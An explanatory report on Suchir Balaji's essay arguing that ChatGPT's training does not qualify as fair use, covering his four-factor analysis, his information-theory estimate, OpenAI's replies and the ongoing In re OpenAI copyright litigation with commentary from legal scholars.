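# Responses to Suchir Balaji's Fair-Use Argument from OpenAI and Legal Commentators

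## What Balaji argued and the legal test he applied

Suchir Balaji was an artificial intelligence researcher who spent nearly four years at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, before leaving in August 2024. On 23 October 2024, he published an essay on his personal website titled *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024). He argued that ChatGPT's use of its training data does not look like fair use, a defence in US law that allows some copying of protected works without permission. OpenAI rejected that conclusion. Copyright lawyers have disagreed about the points he raised, though few have answered him by name.

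Balaji had helped gather and organise the internet data behind ChatGPT. He assumed at the time that OpenAI could use any of it, but changed his mind after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to The New York Times' *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law*, an interview published the same day as his essay. The newspaper had a stake because it had sued OpenAI the previous December, as eDiscovery Today's *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (2024) pointed out. Balaji revealed no inside information about the company, Garfinkle and Schwartz (2025) noted in *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*, so his argument rests on public facts and his reasoning from them. He died in November 2024, and San Francisco's medical examiner and police ruled the death a suicide, as Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) reported in *San Francisco police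 officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide*.

### Fair use and the four factors

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work. It protects expression, meaning the author's own wording, selection and arrangement, but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. Training a language model involves copying on a huge scale, because developers collect text from the web and train the model to predict it. The finished model rarely outputs close copies of that text. Lawsuits against AI companies therefore generally target the initial copying, as Meyer (2024) explained in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, and the companies' standard defence is fair use.

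Congress wrote that defence into Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. The statute, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)* (2022), gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of purposes that can qualify, and it requires courts to consider four factors:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** Commercial copying fares worse than nonprofit copying. A transformative use, which has a further purpose or a different character from the original, fares better, as Eastern Kentucky University explains in its library guide.
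2. **Nature of the copied work.** A novel has stronger protection than a factual report.
3. **Amount used.** Quality counts as well as quantity. Someone who takes a short passage can still lose on this factor if the passage was the "heart" of the work, according to the Copyright Alliance's *What Is Fair Use?*, a guide from a group that represents copyright owners.
4. **Effect on the market for the work.** Courts look at the owner's present sales and also at markets that the owner could enter later, and they ask what would happen if many people copied in the same way.

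Judges weigh the factors together, case by case. Balaji began with factors 4 and 1 because those two tend to decide cases. The Copyright Alliance ranks the factors the same way.

### Factor 4: harm to the market

OpenAI does not publish a list of ChatGPT's training data, so Balaji could not measure the harm to any particular source and relied on indirect evidence. A study in *Scientific Reports* had found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12% after the release of ChatGPT. Users also posted fewer questions per topic. The average age of the accounts asking questions rose, which suggested to Balaji that newcomers were leaving or never joining. He also cited Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares dropped 40% in May 2023 after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

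Balaji claimed only that a chatbot can plausibly hurt the market for the kind of material it learns from. He did not say that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Stack Overflow or Chegg, and he mentioned that the same study found no similar decline on Reddit. The traffic figures support his claim, but they do not show that the copying caused the harm, since a chatbot that had learned programming from other sources might have drawn away the same visitors.

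The other half of his factor 4 argument concerns licences. OpenAI, Google and other developers have paid for training data in deals with Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. Balaji remarked that he could not see why companies would sign such deals if training were fair use anyway, but he treated this as beside the point. He argued that because a market for training licences now exists, a developer who trains on a work without a licence deprives its owner of a fee, and he counted that lost fee as market harm. Showing this licensing-market harm does not require evidence that any reader has stopped using the original. It does assume that the owner was entitled to charge for training, which is part of what a court has to decide when it rules on fair use.

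### Factor 1: purpose, and the problem of substitutes

Balaji based his analysis of factor 1 on the difference between a use that competes with the original and one that harms its market in some other way. Market harm does not by itself rule out fair use. For example, a harsh review that quotes a book may reduce the book's sales, but the quotation can still be fair because people don't read the review in place of the book.

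He traced the idea to *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case in which the defendant had copied parts of a biography of George Washington to produce his own. Justice Joseph Story wrote that a reviewer may quote at length for genuine criticism, but that someone who takes the most important parts in order to replace the original commits piracy. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Fair use*, the test that Congress put into Section 107 more than a century later resembles Story's. The kind of harm Story described, in which people use the new product instead of the copied work, is called market substitution.

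For modern authority, Balaji relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith had licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for a single use in 1984, and Andy Warhol made a silkscreen from it for the magazine. He then made 15 more works from the same photograph. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000 to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, and Goldsmith received nothing, according to the case summary on Justia (2023). JD Supra's *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* recounts the foundation's argument that its use was transformative because Warhol's image had a new meaning, as a comment on the dehumanising effects of celebrity. The Court ruled for Goldsmith, holding that if a copy shares the original's purpose and the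 use is commercial, factor 1 will probably weigh against the copier unless there is some other justification.

One of Balaji's quotations from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* is slightly off. He wrote that courts should consider "transformativeness" only "to the extent necessary" to tell whether the new use has a distinct purpose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor applied those words to the *meaning* of the secondary work. She was limiting how far judges should interpret the art, and whether a use is transformative remained a central question under factor 1. The error does little to weaken his argument, which depends on the Court's concern with substitution, a point he quoted accurately. The law had only recently changed, however, and *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (2023), a guest commentary on Eric Goldman's law blog, predicted a decade or more of renewed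 dispute over fair use.

Because ChatGPT is a commercial product, applying the Warhol test means asking whether it serves the same purpose as the works it was trained on. Balaji thought this was nearly impossible to answer for such a broad product, with training data drawn from the whole internet. He instead asked a narrower question, whether the market harm comes from ChatGPT producing substitutes or arises indirectly, as with a hostile review. He found it "pretty obvious" that most of the harm comes from substitutes.

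His example was a well-known programming puzzle about why a computer asked to add 0.1 and 0.2 will often return 0.30000000000000004. Computers store such numbers in binary with a limited number of digits, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, so the result contains a tiny rounding error. A programmer could once have searched Stack Overflow for an explanation and can now ask ChatGPT. Balaji compared an answer from each. Their wording was not substantially similar, but either would satisfy the person asking, so Stack Overflow loses traffic when programmers ask ChatGPT instead. He added that substitution comes in degrees. An existing answer about 0.2 + 0.4, or a general explanation of floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store decimals), would also solve the puzzle for a reader willing to do some of the thinking.

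The Stack Overflow example shows how a chatbot can take a website's visitors. It is weaker as an example of copyright harm, because the programmer wants a fact about arithmetic, and copyright does not cover facts. Balaji quoted the appeals court's ruling in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Google Books case, which referred to substitutes for the "protected aspects" of the originals. He did not specify in his essay which protected aspects of the Stack Overflow answer ChatGPT had replaced.

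Balaji gave factor 2 only a few lines and considered it the least important of the four. The internet holds both creative writing, which has strong protection, and factual writing, which has weak protection. Most of it has some protection, so he thought the factor was unlikely to help ChatGPT much.

### Factor 3: measuring the amount used

One can measure how much of a work ChatGPT uses by looking at either the training data or the model's outputs. Developers copy whole works into the training set, which weighs against fair use. The outputs almost never reproduce a work, so by that measure the amount used is close to zero. Balaji accepted that the output-based measure could favour OpenAI, but he tried to show that it understates the amount used.

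He objected that copyright protects more than exact wording, since otherwise anyone could escape it by changing a few words. A novelist chooses and arranges existing words, and Balaji took copyright to protect the sum of those choices. Information theory measures such choices in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight such options carries three. The average information in a source is its entropy, written H. Predictable text has low entropy. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

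Let X be the training data and Y the model's outputs. H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy of Y given X, the unpredictability that remains in the outputs once the training data is known. The mutual information of the two is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It measures how much knowing the training data reduces uncertainty about the outputs. If the two have nothing to do with each other, it is zero, a property that also follows from the standard definition in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. Balaji divided it by the information in the original to get what he called relative mutual information (RMI):

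RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

An RMI of 1 would mean that all the information in the original reappears in the outputs.

Nobody can compute this directly for ChatGPT. H(Y|X) is easy to estimate, since a trained model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. H(Y) is out of reach, because it describes the outputs across every training set the developer might have used. Balaji got round the obstacle with an assumption, that the outputs overall have at least as much entropy as the training data, or H(Y) ≥ H(X). A model that fits its data perfectly would have equal entropy, he reasoned, and so would one that memorises its data, while a model that fits badly may add noise and have more. Putting H(X) in place of H(Y) can then only make the result smaller, which gives a lower bound:

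RMI = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(X) ≥ [H(X) − H(Y|X)] / H(X) = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(X)

Balaji set H(X) at 0.95 bits per character, the midpoint of Shannon's range. If a ChatGPT reply has an entropy of 0.26 bits per character, then 0.26/0.95 is about 0.27, and the bound is 1 − 0.27, or 73%. A more predictable reply, with 0.06 bits per character, gives 94%. From a handful of sample replies, Balaji estimated that between 73% and 94% of the output corresponds to information in the training data.

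He used a small experiment to show why low entropy might point to copying. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on part of Shakespeare's works and prompted it with "First Citizen:". After training on each passage once, the model produced new, incoherent text with high entropy. After five repetitions it mixed memorised and new material, and after ten it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*. In his account, however, ChatGPT's entropy is low mainly because OpenAI trains it further on human ratings of its answers, which makes them less random. OpenAI uses this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly to stop ChatGPT making things up.

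The percentages depend much more on the assumption that H(Y) ≥ H(X) than on the choice of 0.95. With Shannon's lowest figure the range becomes roughly 57% to 90%, and with his highest 80% to 95%. The assumption fails for a program that prints the same sentence whatever data its developer gives it. Its output has no entropy, so the formula returns 100%, even though the output contains no information from the data. Training on human ratings may also reduce the entropy of ChatGPT's output to some extent. If it lowered H(Y) to 0.5 bits per character, the true figure for the 73% reply would be about 25%. Balaji warned that his numbers could be overestimates for this reason, though he still thought the link between low entropy and borrowed information was clear.

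RMI also does not measure the portion taken from a particular copyrighted work, which is what matters under factor 3. Balaji's X is the whole training set, and the information in it includes spelling, grammar and common knowledge as well as protected expression. A figure of 73% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT has taken 73% of anyone's article. A percentage could not settle the factor anyway, because no fixed share of a work is automatically safe to copy, according to Northeastern State University's copyright guidance.

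Balaji called his analysis "pretty rough" and said that exact measurement was an open research question. His argument required only that more than a trivial amount of information from the training data reach the outputs. In that case, even measuring the amount used by what appears in the outputs would not clearly support fair use.

Balaji wrote that none of the four factors seemed to weigh in favour of ChatGPT. He added that similar arguments could apply to many other generative AI products, although he had said at the outset that fair use depends on the individual case. He went further in his interview with The New York Times, which reported that he had concluded that OpenAI's use of copyrighted data broke the law.

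## OpenAI's reply and the position it has taken in court

OpenAI answered Balaji in October 2024 with a brief statement from a spokesperson, which Meyer reported the day after the essay came out. The spokesperson said the company builds its models "using publicly available data", in a way that fair use protects and that "long-standing and widely accepted legal precedents" support. OpenAI considers this principle "fair to creators, necessary for innovators, and critical for U.S. competitiveness". The spokesperson did not address the fall in Stack Overflow's traffic, the licensing deals or Balaji's calculations.

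### The claims in the statement

Public availability does not remove copyright. Anyone can read an article on a newspaper's website, but a developer who copies it still needs permission or a defence. Publication matters slightly under the second fair-use factor, because courts allow more copying from published works than from unpublished ones.

OpenAI uses the phrase "the public Internet" broadly. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) included books from Library Genesis in that category and acknowledged using them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Library Genesis is a pirate library that the US Trade Representative has listed as a "notorious market" since 2017, according to the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). OpenAI also obtained a research archive of more than 1.8 million New York Times articles under a licence that allowed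 only non-commercial use, according to the news publishers' court brief, as described by the marketing news site PPC Land.

OpenAI's claim that fair use protects the practice restates the conclusion Balaji disputed. The spokesperson also made a legal argument by appealing to precedent, but named no case. The first two rulings on training language models with copyrighted books came in June 2025, eight months after the statement, so OpenAI was relying on decisions about older technologies.

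The rest of the statement is about policy. Section 107 mentions neither innovators nor American competitiveness, but judges may consider a benefit to innovation under factor 4, because the Supreme Court said in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that they may take into account the public benefits of copying. The spokesperson offered no evidence that the practice is fair to creators, which is close to what Balaji was contesting.

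OpenAI had used nearly the same words nine months earlier. On 8 January 2024, in a blog post answering the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that training on publicly available internet materials "is fair use". The post cited the same unnamed precedents and included the same sentence about creators, innovators and competitiveness. OpenAI's reply to Balaji's essay therefore restated a position it already held. Its fuller answers to his points come from its dispute with the newspapers and authors.

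In its January post, OpenAI also wrote that its models learn concepts to apply them to new problems, and it called regurgitation, the word-for-word reproduction of training text, a "rare bug". It accused the Times of provoking the examples in its complaint by pasting long extracts of articles into its prompts. It also argued that no single source, including the Times, matters much to a model that learns from so many. That may be true of each source alone, but factor 4 also covers the effect of widespread copying.

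OpenAI also pointed out that publishers could block its data-collecting software, as the Times had done in August 2023. By then ChatGPT had been available for nine months, so the block came too late to keep Times articles out of the model behind it.

### Substitution and the ownership of facts

In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT is "not in any way a substitute for a subscription to" the Times. It argued that people cannot ordinarily use ChatGPT to call up articles at will, and that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples (CJR, *OpenAI and Microsoft respond to the Times*, 2024).

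Balaji's Stack Overflow example did not depend on copied text. OpenAI's reply to this kind of substitution is that nobody owns facts. According to CJR, it told the court that the Times cannot stop a model from learning facts, just as other news organisations cannot stop the Times from re-reporting their stories.

OpenAI developed both points in *In re OpenAI*, which combines about a dozen lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, OpenAI, its partner Microsoft, and groups of news publishers and authors all asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the material facts are not in real dispute.

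The news publishers' experts argue that ChatGPT substitutes for news because it satisfies people's demand for information, which is close to what Balaji wrote about programmers. OpenAI replied in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the appeals court had already rejected this argument in the Google Books case, holding that sales lost because a reader obtained an unprotected fact do not count under factor 4. This is the nearest OpenAI has come to answering Balaji's main argument. The reply is strong against his floating-point example but less complete where ChatGPT's answer also borrows an author's selection or arrangement.

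### Training and regurgitation

OpenAI argues on factor 1 that journalists and novelists write for human readers, while it copied their work to teach a model the patterns of language. In its motion against the authors, OpenAI described training as a cycle that repeats millions of times. The model receives an excerpt such as "drink red wine with" and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to narrow the gap. OpenAI judges the result mainly by how well the model predicts text it has never seen, and presents this as proof that the company wants general patterns, not stored copies.

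The Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs argue instead that OpenAI copied their books to build a product that generates competing books. Like Balaji, they cite the Supreme Court's concern with substitution in the Warhol case. They also say that the models encode word choice, turns of phrase and characters, which they regard as protected expression.

OpenAI accepts that a model can memorise a passage that it meets many times in training. Balaji's experiment with Shakespeare showed the same effect. To prevent it, the company removes duplicates from the data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters their answers against a list of passages that they are prone to repeat. Its two motions give these results:

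| Test | News articles | Books |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim passages | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages |
| Longest passage in users' conversations | 43 words | 122 words |
| Plaintiffs' experts tried to force the models to copy | Over 250 million prompts produced parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, on average under 4.4% of each | Over 5.3 million prompts produced at most 1,899 words in a row, 0.62% of *A Game of Thrones* |

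The rate in the first row is low partly because it is a share of all conversations, and many people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news or novels. OpenAI's expert also ran a more direct test, with prompts about 710 randomly chosen news articles, and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers.

These figures support OpenAI on factor 3 if the court measures the amount used by what reaches the public. They do not refute Balaji's estimates of relative mutual information, which he meant to capture paraphrase as well. But those estimates do not separate protected expression from facts, and OpenAI's defence depends on that distinction.

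For factor 2, OpenAI stresses that the news articles are factual, citing examples such as sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. These are easy cases because most reporting contains more of the author's own expression than a list of scores does. Novels are a harder case for OpenAI, which argues that it used only their non-expressive aspects.

### Evidence of market harm

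Balaji had relied on indirect evidence from Stack Overflow and Chegg, but OpenAI hired economists to look for harm to the plaintiffs themselves. Avi Goldfarb analysed data on individual users and, according to OpenAI, found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. There was too little data to do this for two of the smaller publishers, so he examined their overall traffic and again found no effect. Another economist, Gregory Leonard, compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not used in training, and found no statistically significant difference.

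OpenAI says that the plaintiffs have produced no empirical study to contradict either economist. It adds that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, but a growing business can still lose readers to a competitor.

Goldfarb's result does not refute the Stack Overflow study, which concerned a different kind of site. OpenAI offers a reason why newspapers might lose fewer visitors to chatbots. More than 95% of the Times articles in the case date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and old news does little to satisfy demand for today's. An old answer to a programming question can stay useful for years, so a chatbot that has learned it may take more visitors from a site like Stack Overflow.

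The publishers argue that OpenAI has the burden of proving that its copying did no harm. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reported that they quote Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question", in contrast to a search engine's list of links. They also cite figures from the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. According to PPC Land, in June 2025 Google was collecting 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI was collecting 1,500. The ratio shows how little traffic OpenAI returns to publishers, but not how many readers they lost. Much of their other evidence is redacted.

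OpenAI rejects Balaji's licensing argument as circular, since a copyright owner can charge for training only if training is not already fair use.

### The Justice Department's intervention

The U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States*, dated 1 September 2026. The government is not a party to the case. A federal statute allows it to file such statements without the court's permission, but Judge Stein is free to ignore them, as the law professor Matthew Sag explained.

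The department's lawyers began from the principle in the Warhol ruling that a court must examine the specific use the owner is complaining about. They treated training and producing answers as separate uses. They argued that training on its own reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot provide a substitute for anyone's article. An owner who finds that a particular answer copies too much can sue over that answer.

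If Stein accepted this division, much of Balaji's analysis would become irrelevant to training, because the harm Balaji described came from people reading ChatGPT's answers. Sag broadly agrees with the department but thinks it separated training from outputs too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them, and writes that it would be artificial to say those outputs are no evidence of why the developer copied the books. He thinks a court should analyse the two uses separately but still consider evidence about outputs when it judges training. Balaji's approach could then still bear on training, though Sag does not think that occasional regurgitation under abnormal prompting makes training unfair.

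The department also argued that outputs cause relevant harm only if they substantially resemble protected expression. It therefore rejected market dilution, the theory that large numbers of new AI-written works can count as harm. Its lawyers noted that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and that nobody thinks she owed him money for the books she later wrote.

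The policy claims in OpenAI's reply to Balaji reappear here at greater length. The department warned that compulsory licensing would weaken American companies against foreign rivals and threaten national security, and that only the largest technology firms might be able to afford the fees. Sag would be surprised if a court gave such concerns as its reason for a ruling, but he expects that they could have some unstated influence.

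### Where the case stands

On 23 October 2026, the news publishers filed a 76-page answer to OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions. They argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them live to answer a user's question is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Times also disputes OpenAI's reliance on the two California rulings of June 2025. It says the authors in those cases failed to show that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

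A week later, in a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone", OpenAI accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday" and quoted 20 supportive court filings. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the post mentioned none of the filings for the other side. The post also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

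On 6 November, Stein admitted 56 amicus briefs, which outsiders submit to advise the court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and several library associations supported OpenAI and Microsoft, while the Copyright Alliance, ProPublica and the economist Joseph Stiglitz were among those backing the plaintiffs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Sag's brief formally supported neither party, although OpenAI had included it among its 20 excerpts.

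In November 2024, shortly before Balaji's death, lawyers for the Times named him in a court filing as someone likely to hold relevant documents. Such documents could help establish what OpenAI copied and what its staff knew. His essay instead applies the law to public facts, which is the judge's task. Meyer had predicted that Balaji's analysis would probably play some role in the lawsuits, but the Justice Department did not mention it in its statement.

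As of late November 2026, OpenAI's running page on the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, listed no ruling on the motions for summary judgment. If Stein denies any part of them, the remaining claims could go to trial in 2027.

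## Lawyers who rejected the argument, and the Google Books precedent

In the New York Times article about Balaji, Mark Lemley, who teaches intellectual property law at Stanford, disagreed that services like ChatGPT violate copyright law. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property attorney, told the newspaper it was time for Congress to step in, according to Futurism's *Fair Misuse*. In February 2025, Hulbert told Garfinkle and Schwartz that Balaji's essay read like "the argument of a really smart non-lawyer" who had read up on the subject without understanding it thoroughly. Another intellectual property lawyer told them that Balaji's analysis "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways". That lawyer spoke anonymously because of the conspiracy theories about Balaji's death.

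In their published remarks to Garfinkle and Schwartz, the two specialist lawyers gave their impressions of the essay, but neither identified a specific error that readers could check. Lemley's reasons are easier to find because he had been writing about machine learning and copyright for years.

Lemley also had clients in the dispute. When Balaji's essay came out, he was defending Meta against authors who had sued over its use of their books, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford Law prof fires Meta as client*. He was also defending the image-generator company Stability AI, Jacqueline Charlesworth noted in *Generative AI’s Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025). He dropped Meta in January 2025 in protest at Mark Zuckerberg's conduct, but said he still thought the company was on the right side of the copyright case, according to SFGate's *Prominent Bay Area lawyer skewers Mark Zuckerberg, fires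 Meta as a client* (2025). He had little reason to flatter Meta by then, so the view was probably his own.

A month before Balaji's essay, Lemley had written in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024) that copyright law "correctly permits" training models like ChatGPT. He thought occasional outputs resembling a particular work raised a somewhat harder problem. His reasoning goes back to "Fair Learning", a 2021 article he wrote with Bryan Casey. They argued that machine-learning systems generally copy works for "the ideas, facts, and linguistic structure", which nobody owns.

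Lemley's defence of training depends on the outputs not infringing. AI and Copyright's *the rare bug is an existential threat* (2025) reports him saying that OpenAI will probably have to settle with the Times because the newspaper found outputs that are copies. He therefore saw copied text as a serious legal risk for OpenAI, while Balaji thought an answer could cause harm without copying any text.

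### Authors Guild v. Google

Lawyers who consider training fair rely heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Google Books case. In 2004 Google began scanning books from major research libraries, eventually more than 20 million, many of them still under copyright. Anyone could search the full text for free. The results listed the books that contained the search term and usually showed up to three "snippets" from each book, each about an eighth of a page long. In 2005 three authors sued Google for copying their entire books without permission.

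The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for Google in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* in October 2015. Writing for the court, Judge Pierre Leval (2015) held that the copying was transformative because it gave the public information *about* the books. A reader could find every book that mentioned an obscure name, and a linguist could trace when writers stopped treating "the United States" as a plural. Both tasks required copying the entire text, so the copying of whole books did not count heavily against Google under factor 3. The court gave more weight to how much text the public could see.

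Google had taken steps to keep that amount small. Repeating a search brought up the same snippets. The company permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, because a single snippet might be all a reader wanted.

The authors also claimed that Google had deprived them of licensing fees, much as Balaji later said of OpenAI. Leval rejected this because an author has no exclusive right to supply information about her own book, and because the licences that did exist were for very different functions from Google's. OpenAI can use the first reason if a court accepts that a trained model holds only information about its sources. The second reason helps OpenAI less, because it has paid publishers for the right to train on their work.

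The Google Books decision carries particular weight in New York because it came from the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Judge Stein's court and whose decisions he has to follow. He is free to disagree with the California judges who ruled on AI training in 2025. His ruling will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training a language model is fair use, as Sag noted in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*.

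Leval also addressed an objection very close to Balaji's point about Stack Overflow. If a student needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio and a snippet gives the answer, the student no longer needs the biography it came from. The court accepted that Google would cost authors some sales this way. But it held that the loss had to be significant to count against fair use, and that a sale lost over a historical fact is generally not a copyright concern, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained in its summary of the ruling.

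Balaji's programmer, who wants a fact about binary arithmetic, is in the same position as the student. OpenAI's case is easier than Google's in one respect, because Google displayed the author's own sentences, while Balaji conceded that ChatGPT's explanation was not substantially similar to the one on Stack Overflow. Balaji quoted the Google Books ruling but did not discuss the court's treatment of facts.

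OpenAI's case is harder than Google's in another respect. Google designed its snippets to be poor replacements for books, and Leval approved them only "under present conditions". ChatGPT is meant to give a complete answer. A Stack Overflow page is also more like a dictionary entry than a biography, because a visitor usually wants only one short passage. Facts are still not protected expression, but Leval was judging a product much less able to replace its sources. Sag, who thinks training is fair use, accepts that a court could count some indirect harm of this kind.

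### Training as non-expressive use

Sag has spent more than fifteen years building a general theory from cases like Google Books. He calls a use non-expressive when a machine copies a work to analyse it and does not pass on the author's expression to a new audience. The audience matters because copyright gives authors control over how the public receives their expression. Sag argues that a copy nobody reads cannot replace the original.

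Several older rulings fit this description. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the company behind the plagiarism detector Turnitin stored students' essays to compare new ones against them. Both defendants copied entire works for commercial reasons, and both won. Neither offered the copied works to customers to read.

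In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) told Judge Stein that the same principle covers language models. Training begins with literal copying, but Sag describes any one text's influence on the model as typically "microscopic". The model's output usually looks nothing like a copy of any text it was trained on. He therefore considers training highly transformative, and thinks this makes OpenAI's commercial motive almost irrelevant.

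Memorisation is an obvious weak point in Sag's theory, because a model that recites a chapter of a novel has passed on the author's expression. Sag acknowledges that models memorise some text and that a tiny percentage can still be a large amount, since 0.001% of a trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) is ten million tokens. But he would judge a model by what it produces in realistic conditions, so a passage that researchers can extract only through elaborate prompting would have little bearing on fair use. OpenAI's search of its users' conversations, which found very few copied passages, is the kind of evidence Sag has in mind.

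Edward Lee, another law professor, argues in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* that training has a further purpose because developers copy existing works to create a new technology, which is not what the works' authors were trying to do. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lee (2025) quoted a California judge's explanation that a model takes in text to learn "statistical patterns" in how people use words together. The judge added that this "is not how a human reads a book". The remark supports Lee's claim that training differs in purpose from reading, but it also contradicts a popular defence of AI companies, that a model learns from books just as a student does.

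One problem with Lee's argument is that almost anyone who builds a new product can make it. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes, a company that recorded television broadcasts and let its customers search them by keyword. The tool was new and useful, but that was not enough to make the copying fair, because customers could also watch substantial segments of the programmes.

### The objection that models exploit expression

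Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, thinks that Sag and the AI companies have misread the older cases. Google wanted to build an index, and Accolade wanted to make compatible cartridges. Neither purpose depended on how well the copied material was written. Charlesworth argues that the developer of a language model copies good prose because it is good, and uses it to generate more. Google Books also helped readers find the originals, sometimes with a link to buy them, while a chatbot can leave readers with no reason to look for the originals.

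She supports this with an admission from Lemley and Casey, who wrote in "Fair Learning" (2021) that training a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande raised a much "tougher" question than copying for non-expressive ends. At the time, few people had used a system that could write songs or essays on request. Generating text and images has since become the main business of several AI companies.

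Part of Charlesworth's case rests on the disputed claim that developers encode training works "token by token" into the model, where they remain. Models do retain some passages, but OpenAI's evidence suggests that most text is hard to recover. Lemley is unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for recreating it on request, according to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026). Charlesworth's legal point does not depend on the storage claim, because a developer can profit from how authors write even if the model keeps none of their sentences. Sag answers that copyright does not cover such a benefit. Nobody owns style or grammar, and he dismisses talk of models "absorbing" expressive value as vague.

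The Copyright Alliance adds that the Warhol decision significantly undermined the fair-use rulings on which OpenAI relies. Under Warhol, courts consider whether the copy shares the original's purpose, so much depends on how a judge describes what OpenAI did. OpenAI's purpose sounds much closer to that of journalism if the judge calls it "producing text that answers readers' questions" rather than "learning statistical patterns."

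The Alliance overstates how much the Warhol ruling weakened Google Books, which the Supreme Court quoted with approval in that ruling. Warhol's foundation had also licensed an image that visibly reproduced Goldsmith's photograph, while most ChatGPT answers reproduce nothing comparable. The Alliance's claim that a transformative purpose does not settle the case is stronger. Leval had warned in 2015 that the word "transformative" was not a "sufficient key" to fair use.

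These lawyers also disagree about who should decide. Lee advised Congress to wait for the courts. Charlesworth thinks Congress should decide whether to grant an exemption as broad as the one AI companies want, a view closer to what Hulbert told the Times.

### Relative mutual information as a legal measure

Balaji's relative mutual information (RMI) counts all the information that ChatGPT's outputs share with the training data, whether or not copyright protects it. Suppose one could divide the training data X into protected expression, P, and unprotected material, U, such as facts, grammar and stock phrases. The information that the outputs Y share with the data would then split in two:

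I(X;Y) = I(U;Y) + I(P;Y|U)

The term I(U;Y) is the information the outputs share with unprotected material. The term I(P;Y|U) is the additional information they share with protected expression, and it is the only part that matters to a copyright claim. Balaji estimated an RMI of 73% for one reply, which on his assumptions shares 0.69 of its 0.95 bits per character with the training data. His formula gives 73% regardless of how much of that shared information is protected. Protected expression would account for 0.09 bits, or about 9% of the total, if facts and grammar account for 0.60 of the shared bits, and for none if they account for all 0.69.

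Two Supreme Court cases show how far the measure can differ from the law. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Court held that an ordinary alphabetical telephone directory lacked the originality that copyright requires. A rival who reprinted all the listings would have an RMI of 1 but would not infringe. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine lost after printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, or about 0.15% of its roughly 200,000 words.

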